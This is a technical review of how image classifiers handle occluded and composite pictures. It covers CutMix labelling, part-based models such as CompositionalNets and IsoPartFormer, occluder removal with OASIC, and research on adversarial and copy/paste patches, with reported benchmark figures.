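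The theorem establishes equal contributions only for training pictures, so it doesn't prove this for real composites. Each training picture also has a single feature, so replacing the patch that contains it removes all the real evidence. The proof also requires features that don't overlap, far fewer pictures than there are numbers in a patch, and the assumed order of learning speeds. Oh and Yun saw the same pattern in a small simulation that broke some of these conditions. But they warn that CutMix also memorises noise, which could hurt a real network. If grass counts as much towards "dog" as the dog's face does, the network may come to depend more on backgrounds.

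### When area is a poor measure of content

If the pasted rectangle shows only the lawn behind a cat, CutMix still adds "cat" to the label. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues measured how often this happens in *OA-CutMix* (2026) by outlining the objects in ImageNet with a segmentation program. CutMix's area-based label differed from the share of visible object pixels by 21.5 percentage points on average. In 13.3 per cent of mixtures the pasted rectangle showed no part of the donor object. In another 3.7 per cent it hid the host object completely, but the host's class still received 45.4 per cent of the label on average. Among the smallest fifth of objects, such errors affected a third of the mixtures.

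Their repair leaves the picture unchanged and calculates the label from the visible object. If f_A and f_B are the numbers of visible object pixels from the host and the donor, the host's share is

λ = f_A / (f_A + f_B)

Suppose the rectangle in the worked case hides 2,000 of the dog's 10,000 pixels and shows 2,000 of the cat's 20,000. With 8,000 dog pixels and 2,000 cat pixels visible, the label changes from 0.7 "dog" to 0.8. In a second version, f_A and f_B are the visible fractions of each object, here 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 0.89. A rectangle that shows only lawn adds nothing to the label in either version.

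The version based on fractions raised average accuracy across three data sets of ordinary pictures from 74.0 to 75.9 per cent for two DeiT networks and from 75.3 to 76.3 per cent for two ResNets. The version based on pixel counts reduced the ResNets' calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 9.1 to 4.3 percentage points. Better calibration is useful for deciding when a classifier should abstain.

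Nauen and colleagues conclude that correcting the label is enough to match methods that choose better regions to paste, but their own control weakens this conclusion. Labels calculated from the outlines of objects in unrelated pictures from other classes still produced between a fifth and three fifths of the full accuracy gain on small ImageNet pictures. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than correct labels, perhaps from labels that are less often close to an even split between the two classes. Calculating labels from outlines, even correct ones, also assumes that a dog's flank is as informative as its face.

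TransMix addresses that last problem with attention. In a ViT, the class token gives every patch i an attention weight a_i. Chen and colleagues set the host's share of the label to the sum of these weights over the patches that show the host:

λ = Σ_{i in host} a_i

In practice, each class's share of the label was the average of its share of the image area and its share of the network's attention. If the dog picture filled 70 per cent of a mixed image and attracted 90 per cent of the attention, the dog's share of the label would be 0.8. Training with these labels raised DeiT-S's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.8 to 80.7 per cent. The network also did better at every tested proportion of blanked patches, especially when more than 70 per cent were missing, and its average accuracy on shuffled pictures rose from 58.4 to 62.8 per cent.

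The drawback is that the network helps to label its own training images, so if it attends to the wrong region, the label will be wrong too. SaliencyMix and PuzzleMix, which instead use a map of important regions to choose what to paste, did no better than plain CutMix with this network in the same comparison.

### Mixtures that resemble a third class

Mixing two images can also produce an example that belongs to a third class. If three classes lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, an equal blend of the outer two falls on the middle one, but it is labeled as a mix of only the outer two. Researchers call this manifold intrusion. Training on such mixtures could cause the third-class errors that mixing is supposed to reduce.

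*MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (2018) proposed AdaMixUp, which trains two extra networks alongside the classifier. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), one generates mixing proportions and the other predicts whether a mixture would collide with a real class. On CIFAR-100, AdaMixUp lowered the error of a ResNet-18 from 25.6 to 21.0 per cent. Without the collision detector, the error was 24.8 per cent, so most of the gain depended on the detector, but on CIFAR-10 removing it raised the error by only 0.3 points.

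*GenLabel* (2022) found that collisions lowered accuracy on several of 38 OpenML data sets, and proposed relabeling the mixtures using generative models. Local Mixup, from *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022), avoids mixing examples that are far apart.

Collisions may be uncommon in photographs, however. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measured the distance in a network's feature space from mixtures of CIFAR-100 pictures to the nearest example of any other class. The average distance was between 0.45 and 0.47 for five mixing methods, and the paper suggests that most mixtures fall into empty space between classes. A few harmful collisions are still possible, but the result is a reason to check for them before adding two networks to prevent them. CutMix probably causes fewer collisions than mixup, since each region of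 a CutMix image still looks like an ordinary photograph.

### Seams and natural occluders

Every CutMix image contains a rectangle with sharp edges, so a network could learn to associate straight edges with a divided label. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about TransMix. The edges may attract attention to a pasted patch even if it contains nothing useful, which would give the patch too large a share of the label.

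One proposed fix is to replace CutMix's rectangular masks with irregular ones, as FMix does. *FMix* tested how much each method distorts the data by training image-compressing networks on mixed images and estimating how much information they kept about real ones. The scores were 70.4 for mixup, 83.2 for CutMix and 83.7 for FMix. The difference between CutMix and FMix is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it isn't evidence that rectangular edges do much harm. Irregular masks also have sharp edges, and differ only in that their shape is harder to predict. Another option is to blur or blend the edges, as some methods for training object detectors do.

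The seam control described earlier can test a trained network for this fault. If pasting a square from one dog picture into another lowers a CutMix network's confidence much more than that of a network trained without mixing, the edge of the square has probably become a cue.

A bigger worry is that the gains may not extend to real occlusion. Patch Mixing helped CNNs greatly with inserted squares but much less with photographs of real occluders. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, even a Swin-B trained with mixup scored far lower on objects partly hidden by real occluders than on those hidden by artificial ones, although the paper gives the usual argument that mixed images teach a network about parts.

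The natural fix is to train on occluders that look more like the expected ones. A developer can cut out branches, hands or boxes, paste them over objects at realistic sizes, soften their edges and keep the original image's label. Photographs of real occlusion would be better, but they are harder to collect in large numbers.

### Masked pretraining

Masked pretraining, or masked image modelling, uses no class labels. In a masked autoencoder, the loss compares each patch x̂_i that the network fills in with the original x_i, over the set H of hidden patches:

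L = (1/|H|) Σ_{i in H} ‖x̂_i − x_i‖²

After a network has learned to fill in the hidden patches of images, the developer removes the part that draws the patches and trains the rest as a classifier. To fill in a dog's missing ear, the network has to use the position of the head, so the patch-filling task could teach it both the parts and their arrangement. But the task could also teach it to infer objects from their surroundings. The visible patches always come from the same picture, so the network gets no practice with images where a piece of a cat conflicts with the rest of a dog.

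There is little evidence on occlusion. BEiT-v2-L, a model with masked pretraining, beat every person on LAION-C's stickers but did poorly on its geometric shapes. *Masked Autoencoders are Robust Data Augmentors* (2022) instead used a masked autoencoder to redraw hidden parts of training pictures, then trained a classifier on the results. This classifier made the fewest errors of three training methods when everything outside a central square was blank. Such a border mostly hides the background, so the test is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a missing head. The test also measures the effect of redrawn training pictures, not of masked pretraining on the classifier itself.

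### Do large pretrained models still benefit?

Most of the results so far come from networks that started from random weights. Today developers more often fine-tune a model that has already learned from a huge image collection. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, fine-tuned two such models to distinguish 200 species of bird and 196 types of car. Their own method pastes important regions of a picture back into the same picture, adds fractal patterns and leaves the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures was:

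| Model and pictures | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix | S²-FracMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, birds | 80.0% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 82.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, cars | 87.1% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, birds | 88.6% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-S, cars | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 88.7% |

No method changed DINOv2's accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The tests used about 5,800 bird pictures and 8,000 car pictures, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Islam and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 had already learned much of the robustness that training on mixed images provides. Mixup and CutMix each raised CLIP's accuracy on cars by more than a point, but CutMix slightly lowered its accuracy on birds.

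Nauen and colleagues report a much worse result for CutMix. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, CutMix lowered accuracy from 86.0 to 72.1 per cent on aircraft and from 90.2 to 76.6 on cars, while mixup raised both slightly. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because on birds, plain CutMix scored 49.6 per cent, but labels calculated from unrelated pictures raised this to more than 81. The training procedure may have caused the drop, since *InstructMixup* (2026) found mixup and CutMix within about 1.2 points of each other on the same three datasets.

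These comparisons measured accuracy on ordinary pictures. A method that doesn't improve that accuracy could still make a model more stable when part of an object is missing, so it remains unknown whether mixed fine-tuning helps large pretrained models with composites. To find out, researchers would need to do little more than run the finished models on masked and mixed versions of the same test pictures.

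### Choosing training pictures and test pictures

The best training method depends on the images a classifier will receive and the output it should give. Cutout or pasted occluders suit a camera that should identify the host regardless of what covers it, because both methods keep the host's label. CutMix is less suitable for that purpose because it gives the donor's class more weight in the label whenever the donor covers more than half the picture, even if the host is still easy to recognise. CutMix suits uses where the probabilities should reflect both classes.

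| Expected composite | Reasonable training | Hold out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain covers, such as a sticker or a dead area of the sensor | Cutout, with varied sizes and colours | Other shapes, including thin lines and grids |
| Objects in front of the host | Pasted cut-outs with the host's label, perhaps with some CutMix | Unused types of occluder, and photographs of real occlusion |
| Pieces of another class | CutMix with labels based on visible objects or attention | Segmented parts in natural positions, such as a cat's head on a dog |
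| Reflections and double exposures | Mixup | Real reflections, or blends from an image generator |

Someone who expects several kinds of composite image can alternate between mixup and a pasting method, as the *RandoMix* results suggest. None of the methods is a clear choice for images with rearranged parts. Training on scattered patches makes a network less dependent on how the parts are arranged, which helps only if the arrangement shouldn't affect the label.

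The test images should differ from the training images in more than the random position of the mask. Testing a CutMix-trained network on new CutMix rectangles measures only how well it handles a kind of composite it was trained on. The developer should keep at least one kind of composite out of both training and the experiments used to choose settings such as mask size. Photographs of real occluders are the best candidates, because artificial tests have often made networks look more robust than they are.

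## Using explicit parts or removing the occluder

Training on masked or mixed images changes what a network learns, but the trained classifier still adds up evidence from the whole image, including any occluders or parts of other classes. Other methods change how the classifier processes an image. One represents an object as a set of parts and ignores positions where no expected part appears. Another finds the occluder and paints over it before classifying the rest of the image.

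### CompositionalNets

A CompositionalNet keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary CNN but replaces its final layers with a statistical model of where parts occur. Kortylewski, Yuille and colleagues introduced the design in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. The model is generative, which means that it calculates how likely the observed features would be if the picture showed a given class. It has four components:

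1. Part-like clusters. At each position i, the CNN produces a list of features f_i, scaled to length 1. A clustering procedure groups the features from all training pictures around centres μ_k. Nobody names the clusters, but many respond to recognisable things, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus. The likelihood of a feature under cluster k is proportional to exp(30 μ_k · f_i), so a feature whose dot product with the centre is 0.9 is about 20 times as likely as one at 0.8.
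2. A map of parts for each class. Weights α_{i,k,y} describe how often cluster k occurs at position i in pictures of class y, which gives p(f_i | y) = Σ_k α_{i,k,y} p(f_i | k). For a car, these weights describe where the tyres should be. Each class has four maps, which roughly correspond to different viewpoints.
3. An outlier model. Five further sets of weights, learned from photographs without any of the target objects, describe which clusters occur in pictures generally. They are the same at every position.
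4. A choice at each position. The network uses either the class's map or the outlier model, whichever explains the feature better.

If e_{i,y}^m is the log-likelihood of the feature at position i under map m of class y, and o_i is its log-likelihood under the outlier model, the score for the class is

s_y = max_m Σ_i max(e_{i,y}^m, o_i)

The outlier model limits how much an unexpected feature can lower a class's score. As an invented example, suppose a picture has 49 positions, a cat's head replaces a dog's head at six of them, and the outlier model scores 0 everywhere. Each of the 43 body positions scores 3 under the dog map and 1 under the cat map, while each head position scores −20 under the dog map and 5 under the cat map. Without the outlier model, "dog" gets 129 − 120 = 9 and "cat" gets 43 + 30 = 73. With it, the six head positions count as 0 for "dog", which then wins by 129 to 73.

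The same rule can still produce "cat" if the two bodies look alike. If each body position scored 2.5 under the cat map, "cat" would get 137.5 and win. The outlier model removes the penalty for the missing dog head, but the cat's head still adds evidence for "cat".

#### Results on hidden vehicles

The longer journal version of *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* compared several plain CNNs with CompositionalNets built on top of them. Building a CompositionalNet on ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, raised average accuracy on artificially occluded vehicles from 83.4 to 94.1 per cent. When pasted objects hid 60 to 80 per cent of the vehicle, accuracy rose from 55.9 to 83.3 per cent.

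This gain depended on two extra training terms that kept the clusters and maps close to the features actually observed. Without them, the CompositionalNet averaged only 84.4 per cent, hardly better than the plain network, although it still classified 99.5 per cent of unobstructed vehicles correctly. Training for classification alone had apparently made the parts model work much like an ordinary classifier.

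A second test used real occlusion in everyday photographs from the MS-COCO collection. This table shows accuracy by the share of the vehicle hidden:

| Training pictures | Network | 0% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unobstructed | ResNeXt | 99.5 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 73.9 |
| Unobstructed | CompositionalNet | 99.0 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| With pasted occluders | ResNeXt | 99.6 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
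| With pasted occluders | CompositionalNet | 99.0 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 91.8 |

The CompositionalNet did much better than the plain network when neither had seen occluded objects in training. With occluders pasted into the training pictures, the plain network almost caught up. In the most heavily occluded group, the remaining gap was 2.8 points, or only two of the 73 test pictures. For a few kinds of vehicle, suitable training pictures were therefore nearly as good as a special architecture.

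#### More classes and flexible objects

The advantage was also smaller on a wider range of objects. On 100 ImageNet classes, a CompositionalNet scored 94.2 per cent on unobstructed objects, compared with 97.1 for a ResNeXt trained with Cutout. With 60 to 80 per cent of the object hidden, the CompositionalNet scored 16.0 per cent and the ResNeXt 10.5, down from 29.1 and 20.7 on 25 classes. Neither network was accurate enough to be useful under such heavy occlusion.

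One likely reason is that four fixed maps can describe the main views of a bus but not the many postures of a cat. The paper lists articulated objects, such as animals, among the things the model should handle better. The maps also rely on the object filling the picture in roughly the same way each time, and the researchers cropped the pictures to ensure this.

### Feedback from parts to earlier layers

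In a CNN, an occluder also changes the features next to it, especially in later layers. This may explain why the best layer for building a CompositionalNet depended on how much of the vehicle was hidden. When objects hid 60 to 80 per cent of a vehicle, a version built on VGG-16's fourth pooling layer scored 88.1 per cent, while one built on the fifth and last pooling layer scored 72.8 per cent. The fifth layer was usually better when little was hidden.

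Xiao, Kortylewski and colleagues (2019), in *TDAPNet*, tried to remove this contamination. Their network stores four prototypes for each class, which are typical grids of features, and picks the class with the nearest prototype. It first estimates an attention map A, with high values where features are strong and resemble a known part. This is a separate calculation from the attention layers of a transformer. The distance between a picture's features f and a prototype p is then

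d = ½ ‖A ⊙ f − A ⊙ p‖²

so positions with little attention hardly count. The network also applies the map to an early layer and processes the picture again, up to four times, so that the occluder has less effect on the features around it.

A plain VGG-16 averaged 81.8 per cent accuracy on the artificially hidden vehicles. Prototypes alone raised this to 83.5, partial matching with the attention map to 92.1, and three rounds of feedback to 92.8. Most of the gain therefore came from ignoring the occluder in the comparison. Feedback mattered more when pasted objects hid 60 to 80 per cent of the vehicle, where it raised accuracy from 74.5 to 79.8 per cent. People scored 98.3 per cent at that level of occlusion.

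TDAPNet needs no model of what occluders look like, but its attention map gives more weight to anything that resembles a known part, so it would presumably attend to a wheel or head from another object as readily as to the object's own. On images with real occlusions from MS-COCO, its accuracy averaged 86.4 per cent after training on a different collection of vehicles. This was higher than a plain VGG-16 (81.0) but lower than a plain ResNeXt (87.7).

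### Patches designed to cause errors

Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested whether CompositionalNets also resist patches that an attacker has optimised. The attacks were black-box, meaning that the attacker could submit pictures and see the outputs but could not inspect the network. The success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack turned into errors. On vehicles and similar objects, with up to 10 per cent of the picture covered, the rates were:

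| Network | One textured patch | Four textured patches | One patch optimised pixel by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 trained on attacked pictures | 34.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 7.8% | 24.9% | 18.0% |

The CompositionalNet was not trained on attacked pictures. Its defence weakened as patches covered more of the picture, and textured patches that covered half of it succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time.

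One attack on an image of a vehicle used patches that looked like wheels. The CompositionalNet treated them as occluders and still classified the vehicle correctly. TDAPNet's attention map might let such foreign parts through, but a CompositionalNet also takes into account whether a wheel belongs at that position. This is only one image, though, and the wheel-like patches were in the wrong places.

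The method did much worse on German traffic signs, where two speed limits may differ by a single digit. The CompositionalNet classified only 61.7 per cent of the original signs correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for VGG-16. Cosgrove and colleagues retrained the features to be more specific to each class and let an ordinary CNN decide the cases it was confident about. These changes raised accuracy to 93.0 per cent, but they also raised the success rate of the pixel-by-pixel attack from 43.9 to 75.8 per cent.

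Multiplying accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives the proportion of all signs that were still classified correctly under attack. This proportion was about 35 per cent for the original CompositionalNet, 23 per cent for the improved one and 20 per cent for the VGG-16 trained on attacked pictures. The improved version was far more useful on ordinary signs but lost most of its advantage under this attack.

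### Parts labelled by people

CompositionalNets find their own clusters, which need not match anything a person would call a part. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network called ROCK on parts that people had outlined. ROCK classifies a picture in three stages:

1. A segmentation network assigns each pixel to a part, such as a bird's head, or to the background. Its training uses only part labels.
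2. For each class, the program keeps the largest connected area of each part and checks which areas touch. It compares the results with rules that people have written, such as that a bird's head should join its torso.
3. Each satisfied rule adds to the score of its class. The class with the highest score wins.

If N_r is the number of times rule r holds in the training pictures and P_r is the total confidence of the pixels in the two parts, the score of class c is

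S_c = Σ_{r satisfied} N_r P_r / Σ_r N_r

with both sums over the rules for that class. Rules about parts that are often hidden, such as a cat's legs, therefore carry less weight.

The researchers tested ROCK against small changes spread over the whole picture. In one test, they computed the changes to fool a ResNet-50, then showed the altered pictures to other networks. On 125 ImageNet classes, after an attack with 40 small steps, ROCK scored 33.9 per cent and a ResNeXt-101 scored 9.3 per cent. On ten classes from another collection, ROCK scored 50.0 per cent and the ResNeXt-101 scored 29.9 per cent.

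This comparison probably favours ROCK, because changes designed for one ordinary classifier are more likely to fool another ordinary classifier than a segmentation network. The gap was much smaller when the changes were computed on a third network, with scores of 21.5 and 17.0 on the 125 classes. ROCK's rules block the usual attacks that follow the gradient of a network's loss, so the researchers designed five attacks specifically for ROCK. They report that it remained more robust than ordinary classifiers.

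None of these attacks inserts a part from another class, so they provide little evidence about composites. If a cat's head were placed on a dog's body, ROCK would probably answer "dog", whether or not people agreed. The dog's torso, legs and tail would still satisfy several rules for "dog", while the cat's head would have no cat's torso to join. But if the segmentation network labelled the dog's torso as a cat's, the rules would support the wrong class.

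This method is hard to apply widely because people must outline the parts in thousands of pictures and write rules for every class. In 2022, Li and colleagues knew of only two data sets with part labels for general objects. From the larger one, they removed classes with too few pictures or unsuitable labels, such as cars with only a side mirror labeled, which left 20,509 pictures in 125 classes. Even a complete set of labels would cover only the parts that annotators chose to outline.

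### Encoding each part alone

Some vision transformers (ViTs) present their decision as a sum of evidence from named or discovered parts. As with local readouts, attention makes these explanations unreliable because it mixes information between regions. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much these models depend on this mixing by processing each part with all other patches removed from the ViT's input, then combining the parts using the model's usual rule.

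The table shows accuracy on 200 bird species. "Isolated" means the researchers changed only the input, and "retrained" means they also trained the last layers on isolated parts.

| Model | Original | Isolated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
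| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

SOP is the exception because it already encodes its groups of patches separately, although those groups overlap almost completely. Most of the others lose a lot of accuracy, for more than one reason. A network trained on whole pictures may do badly on fragments because they are unfamiliar. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy with retraining, so unfamiliarity probably explains much of its loss. ProtoViT's regions cover only 16 per cent of the picture on average, and even with all of them encoded together, it scored 22.3 per cent.

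A second test supports the main conclusion more directly. The researchers replaced the pixels of one part, such as a wing, with the picture's average colour and measured how much of the evidence attributed to that part remained. In the five models other than SOP, between 66 and 86 per cent remained, even though the part was no longer visible.

#### IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk and colleagues built their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, to prevent this leakage. It separates the object from the background and divides it into six parts without using part labels. A large ViT then encodes each part alone, and the classifier compares the result with a learned prototype for the same part of every class. It also compares pairs of parts with prototypes for pairs. With f_k for the features of part k, and P_{c,k} for that part's prototype in class c, the logit is

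z_c = s Σ_k w_k (cos(f_k, P_{c,k}) − 1) + (s′/E) Σ_{u,v} (cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) − 1)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, w_k is the part's share of the object's area, and s and s′ are learned constants. The second sum covers the E pairs of parts, with features f_{uv} and prototypes Q_{c,uv}. The terms sum exactly to the logit, as in a local readout, but once the parts have been marked out, each term depends only on the pixels of its own part or pair.

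IsoPartFormer scored 91.9 per cent on the birds, and the same model with ordinary attention scored 92.6, so isolation reduced accuracy only slightly. The complete system needs about 3.5 times as much computation per picture as a plain classifier with the same ViT, mostly for finding the object and its parts.

Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that a pair term detects that two parts occur together, and the pair terms do not model how those parts are arranged. When they stopped the two parts of each pair from attending to each other, accuracy on birds stayed at 91.8 per cent in a matched comparison. The network also encodes each part as if it lay at the centre of the picture, which removes most information about where the part sits on the body.

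### Swapping one part

The researchers next replaced one part of an object with the same part from another class and recorded two answers: the class that the swapped part favoured by itself, and the class predicted for the whole picture. These are some of the results:

| Data set | Part favours donor class | Part favours host class | Whole prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 66.7% | 0.3% | 18.2% |
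| Aircraft | 75.3% | 0.3% | 19.1% |
| Pets | 80.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| Dogs | 57.1% | 0.5% | 17.5% |
| STL-10 (general objects) | 80.4% | 2.8% | 31.5% |
| PASCAL VOC (general objects) | 71.5% | 12.5% | 51.3% |

Across the six data sets with closely related classes, the donor class scored highest for the swapped part in 57 to 80 per cent of cases, while the prediction for the whole picture changed in 9 to 19 per cent. In most of the cases where the donor class did not score highest for the part, a third class did, which is understandable when many species have similar wings. The scores of the other parts hardly changed. A tester can therefore see which part caused a change, which is much harder in a model whose parts exchange information.

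Isolation made predictions change more often in a direct comparison, so the low rate of changed predictions is not evidence that it makes a classifier more stable. The researchers made 1,040 swaps in 200 bird pictures, each using a part from the class that the model ranked second. The prediction changed to the donor's species in 17.2 per cent of swaps with IsoPartFormer and 5.7 per cent with the version that used ordinary attention. In the ordinary-attention version, the swapped part still favoured the original species 86.3 per cent of the time because it took in information from the rest of the bird, which made the model's explanation misleading despite the lower rate of changed predictions.

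An average over all parts also hides how much the most important one matters. In 60 other bird pictures, removing a single part changed the prediction in 2 per cent of cases, whereas replacing it with the same part from the runner-up class changed the prediction to that class in 14 per cent. Replacing the breast and belly did so in 60 per cent. When the researchers started with the part that contributed most, a single swap was enough in 37 of the 60 pictures. Evidence for a competing class thus changed predictions far more often than the loss of a part, although the test had no same-class swaps as a control.

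Some of these changes may be reasonable. One altered image showed a Brewer's blackbird with the wing of a red-winged blackbird, including the red shoulder patch that helps identify that species. The classifier changed its prediction to red-winged blackbird, and many birdwatchers might do the same. Nobody collected human labels for the altered birds, so the number of real errors is unknown.

The swaps also took place inside the network, using the encoded patches of the donor part and keeping the original division into parts. A pasted photograph would add seams, and the program would have to find the object and its parts again, which can fail. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the background with pixels from another picture and reran the whole program, IsoPartFormer's prediction changed in 21.5 per cent of cases, compared with 18.5 per cent for the version with ordinary attention. With the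 original parts kept fixed, the figures were 0 and 6.5 per cent. Since the isolated classifier ignored the background as intended, the changes in IsoPartFormer's predictions came from the earlier step of finding the object and its parts.

### Greying out the occluder

OASIC, Gijzen and colleagues' system, looks for anything that seems out of place, paints it grey and classifies what remains, without dividing the object into parts. Heat maps of the network's attention suggest why foliage and rubble do more harm than grey masks. Attention mostly stayed on the visible parts of the car when the occluder was a grey mask, but often went to the occluder when it had a texture such as foliage or rubble.

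The system processes each picture as follows:

1. It compares the picture's patches with a bank of patches from clean reference pictures, one for each class. Patches unlike anything in the bank get a high anomaly score. The result is a map of scores A_{ij} between 0 and 1, one for each pixel.
2. It chooses a threshold for this picture by Otsu's method, which divides the scores into two groups that differ as clearly as possible. For groups with shares ω_0 and ω_1 of the pixels and average scores μ_0 and μ_1, the method maximises ω_0 ω_1 (μ_0 − μ_1)².
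3. It paints every pixel above the threshold mid-grey.
4. It estimates the severity of the occlusion as the average of all the anomaly scores.
5. It passes the picture to one of several classifiers, choosing the one trained for the closest severity.

If 60 per cent of the pixels had a score of 0.2 and the rest 0.8, the estimated severity would be 0.44, and the system would choose the classifier trained with grey masks over 0 to 40 per cent of the picture. The researchers trained such classifiers in steps of 10 percentage points because each did best near the top of its own range and none did best at every level. Training on grey masks should also reduce missingness bias, since it makes the classifier familiar with grey areas.

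Otsu's method always divides the pixels into two groups, even if nothing covers the object, so some visible parts of a clean picture may turn grey.

#### How well it finds the occluder

The tests used Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 types of car. Gijzen and colleagues covered the cars with irregular shapes filled with real images of vegetation, smoke or rubble. They measured how often a randomly chosen occluded pixel had a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen visible one, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

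| Share of picture hidden | Vegetation | Smoke | Rubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 93.0% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| 60% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| 80% | 66.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

The method worked well until most of the picture was hidden. When rubble covered 80 per cent of it, the method was only slightly better than guessing. When vegetation covered the same amount, OVSeg, a program that takes a written description of what to find, did better (73.9 per cent), but it was close to guessing with smoke and rubble.

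#### What the gains measure

The complete system raised the area under the accuracy curve by 23.7 points over a classifier fine-tuned on unobstructed cars, and by 18.5 points over one trained on cars behind vegetation without greying out. If the area covers the full range of occlusion, these are roughly the gains in average accuracy across all occlusion levels.

The second figure is more impressive because its baseline was also trained on occluded images. It contrasts with the CompositionalNet results, where training on pasted occluders made a plain ResNeXt nearly as accurate as CompositionalNet. But the tasks are quite different. Distinguishing 196 types of car requires more detail than telling a few kinds of vehicle apart, so texture from an occluder may do more harm in the car task.

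The two figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much accuracy a user would lose by keeping only one classifier. Gijzen and colleagues also tested greying out with a single classifier, and severity-based selection without greying out. Their accuracy curves suggest that both components help. The occlusions were artificial, and none were other cars or pieces of cars.

### What each method must know in advance

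None of these methods needs a list of every possible occluder, but each depends on other knowledge:

| Method | Needed before use | How it recognises foreign material |
|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | Class labels, similarly framed objects, and pictures without the target objects | The outlier model explains it better than the class does |
| TDAPNet | Class labels and unobstructed objects | It doesn't resemble any known part |
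| ROCK | Outlined parts and rules for joining them | It has the wrong part label or doesn't join as expected |
| IsoPartFormer | Class labels and a way to separate objects from backgrounds | It has no separate test for foreign parts |
| OASIC | A clean reference picture of each class and classifiers trained for several severities | It doesn't resemble anything in the reference pictures |

OASIC has fairly modest requirements for a camera that may have smoke or branches in its view. Part labels are much more expensive, but they could be worthwhile if a person needs to check why the system predicted a class. A CompositionalNet works best for rigid objects in a few standard views.

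OASIC's method is likely to fail when the foreign material looks like part of another class. If the classes include dogs and cats, the bank contains patches from both. A cat's head on a dog will closely match some of these patches and get low anomaly scores, so it stays in the picture and the classifier still receives conflicting evidence. On Stanford Cars, pasting the front of one car onto another would cause the same problem, because the bank contains the fronts of all 196 types.

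Lowering the threshold would remove more of the cat's head, but also more of the dog. Using a separate bank for each class doesn't solve the problem either, because the cat's head is anomalous relative to the dog bank, while everything except the head is anomalous relative to the cat bank. The system would need the correct class before it could select what to remove.

Position can help identify a foreign part that is in the wrong place. A CompositionalNet can reject a wheel on a car's door because its map has no wheel there, whereas a search for similar patches may accept the wheel anywhere. But when a cat's head replaces a dog's, the head is in the right place, so the classifier has to compare how well the head fits one class with how well the body fits the other. If the animals are similar, the two totals may be nearly equal.

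## Patches chosen to mislead and defences with a guarantee

Most of the tests described so far used convenient inserts, such as a cat's head or a piece of foliage. An attacker can instead search for the insert that most misleads the classifier. A defence that works against ordinary occluders may fail against an insert found this way, so some researchers have built classifiers with a proof that, for certain images, no patch up to a stated size can change the label, whatever it shows.

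### Optimised patches and pasted photographs

An adversarial patch is an image region with pixels chosen to make a classifier err. A program repeatedly adjusts the patch to raise the probability of a wrong class, usually over many photographs at once. The resulting patch exploits the particular network and may not look like anything to a person. A pasted photograph is not optimized in this way, so it contains only the evidence that the object in it provides.

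Optimised patches are much stronger than pasted photographs. The small optimised patches in the PatchGuard tests fooled ResNet-50 almost every time. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted ordinary photographs of a chosen class into other pictures, and ResNet-50 gave that class an average probability of only 0.0024.

Some natural inserts do far better than this average, and optimised patches can help to find them. Casper and colleagues made their patches with an image generator, which gave them recognisable features. One patch that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers tried pasting a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's answer changed from "bee" with 55 per cent confidence to "fly" with 97 per cent. They call this a copy/paste attack, and it is also a clear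 third-class error, since the picture contained no fly.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search for misleading patches in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program compared about 265,000 natural images with optimised patches and kept the ten most effective images for each pair of classes. They paired each ImageNet class with the five that the network most confused it with to test related classes. To test unrelated classes, they paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs.

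| | Related classes | Unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural patches tested | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked at least half the time | 6.9% | 0.1% (one patch) |
| Pairs in which some patch fooled the network on some picture | 4,999 of 5,000 | 87 of 100 |

A patch "worked" if it changed the label to the intended class. The 6.9 per cent is the success rate for images the program had selected as most promising, and random inserts would work much less often. The program had also excluded images that the network associated with the intended class. In a control without that restriction, 10.4 per cent of pieces cut from the middle of photographs of the intended class worked, so these ordinary pieces were more effective than the selected pieces of other things.

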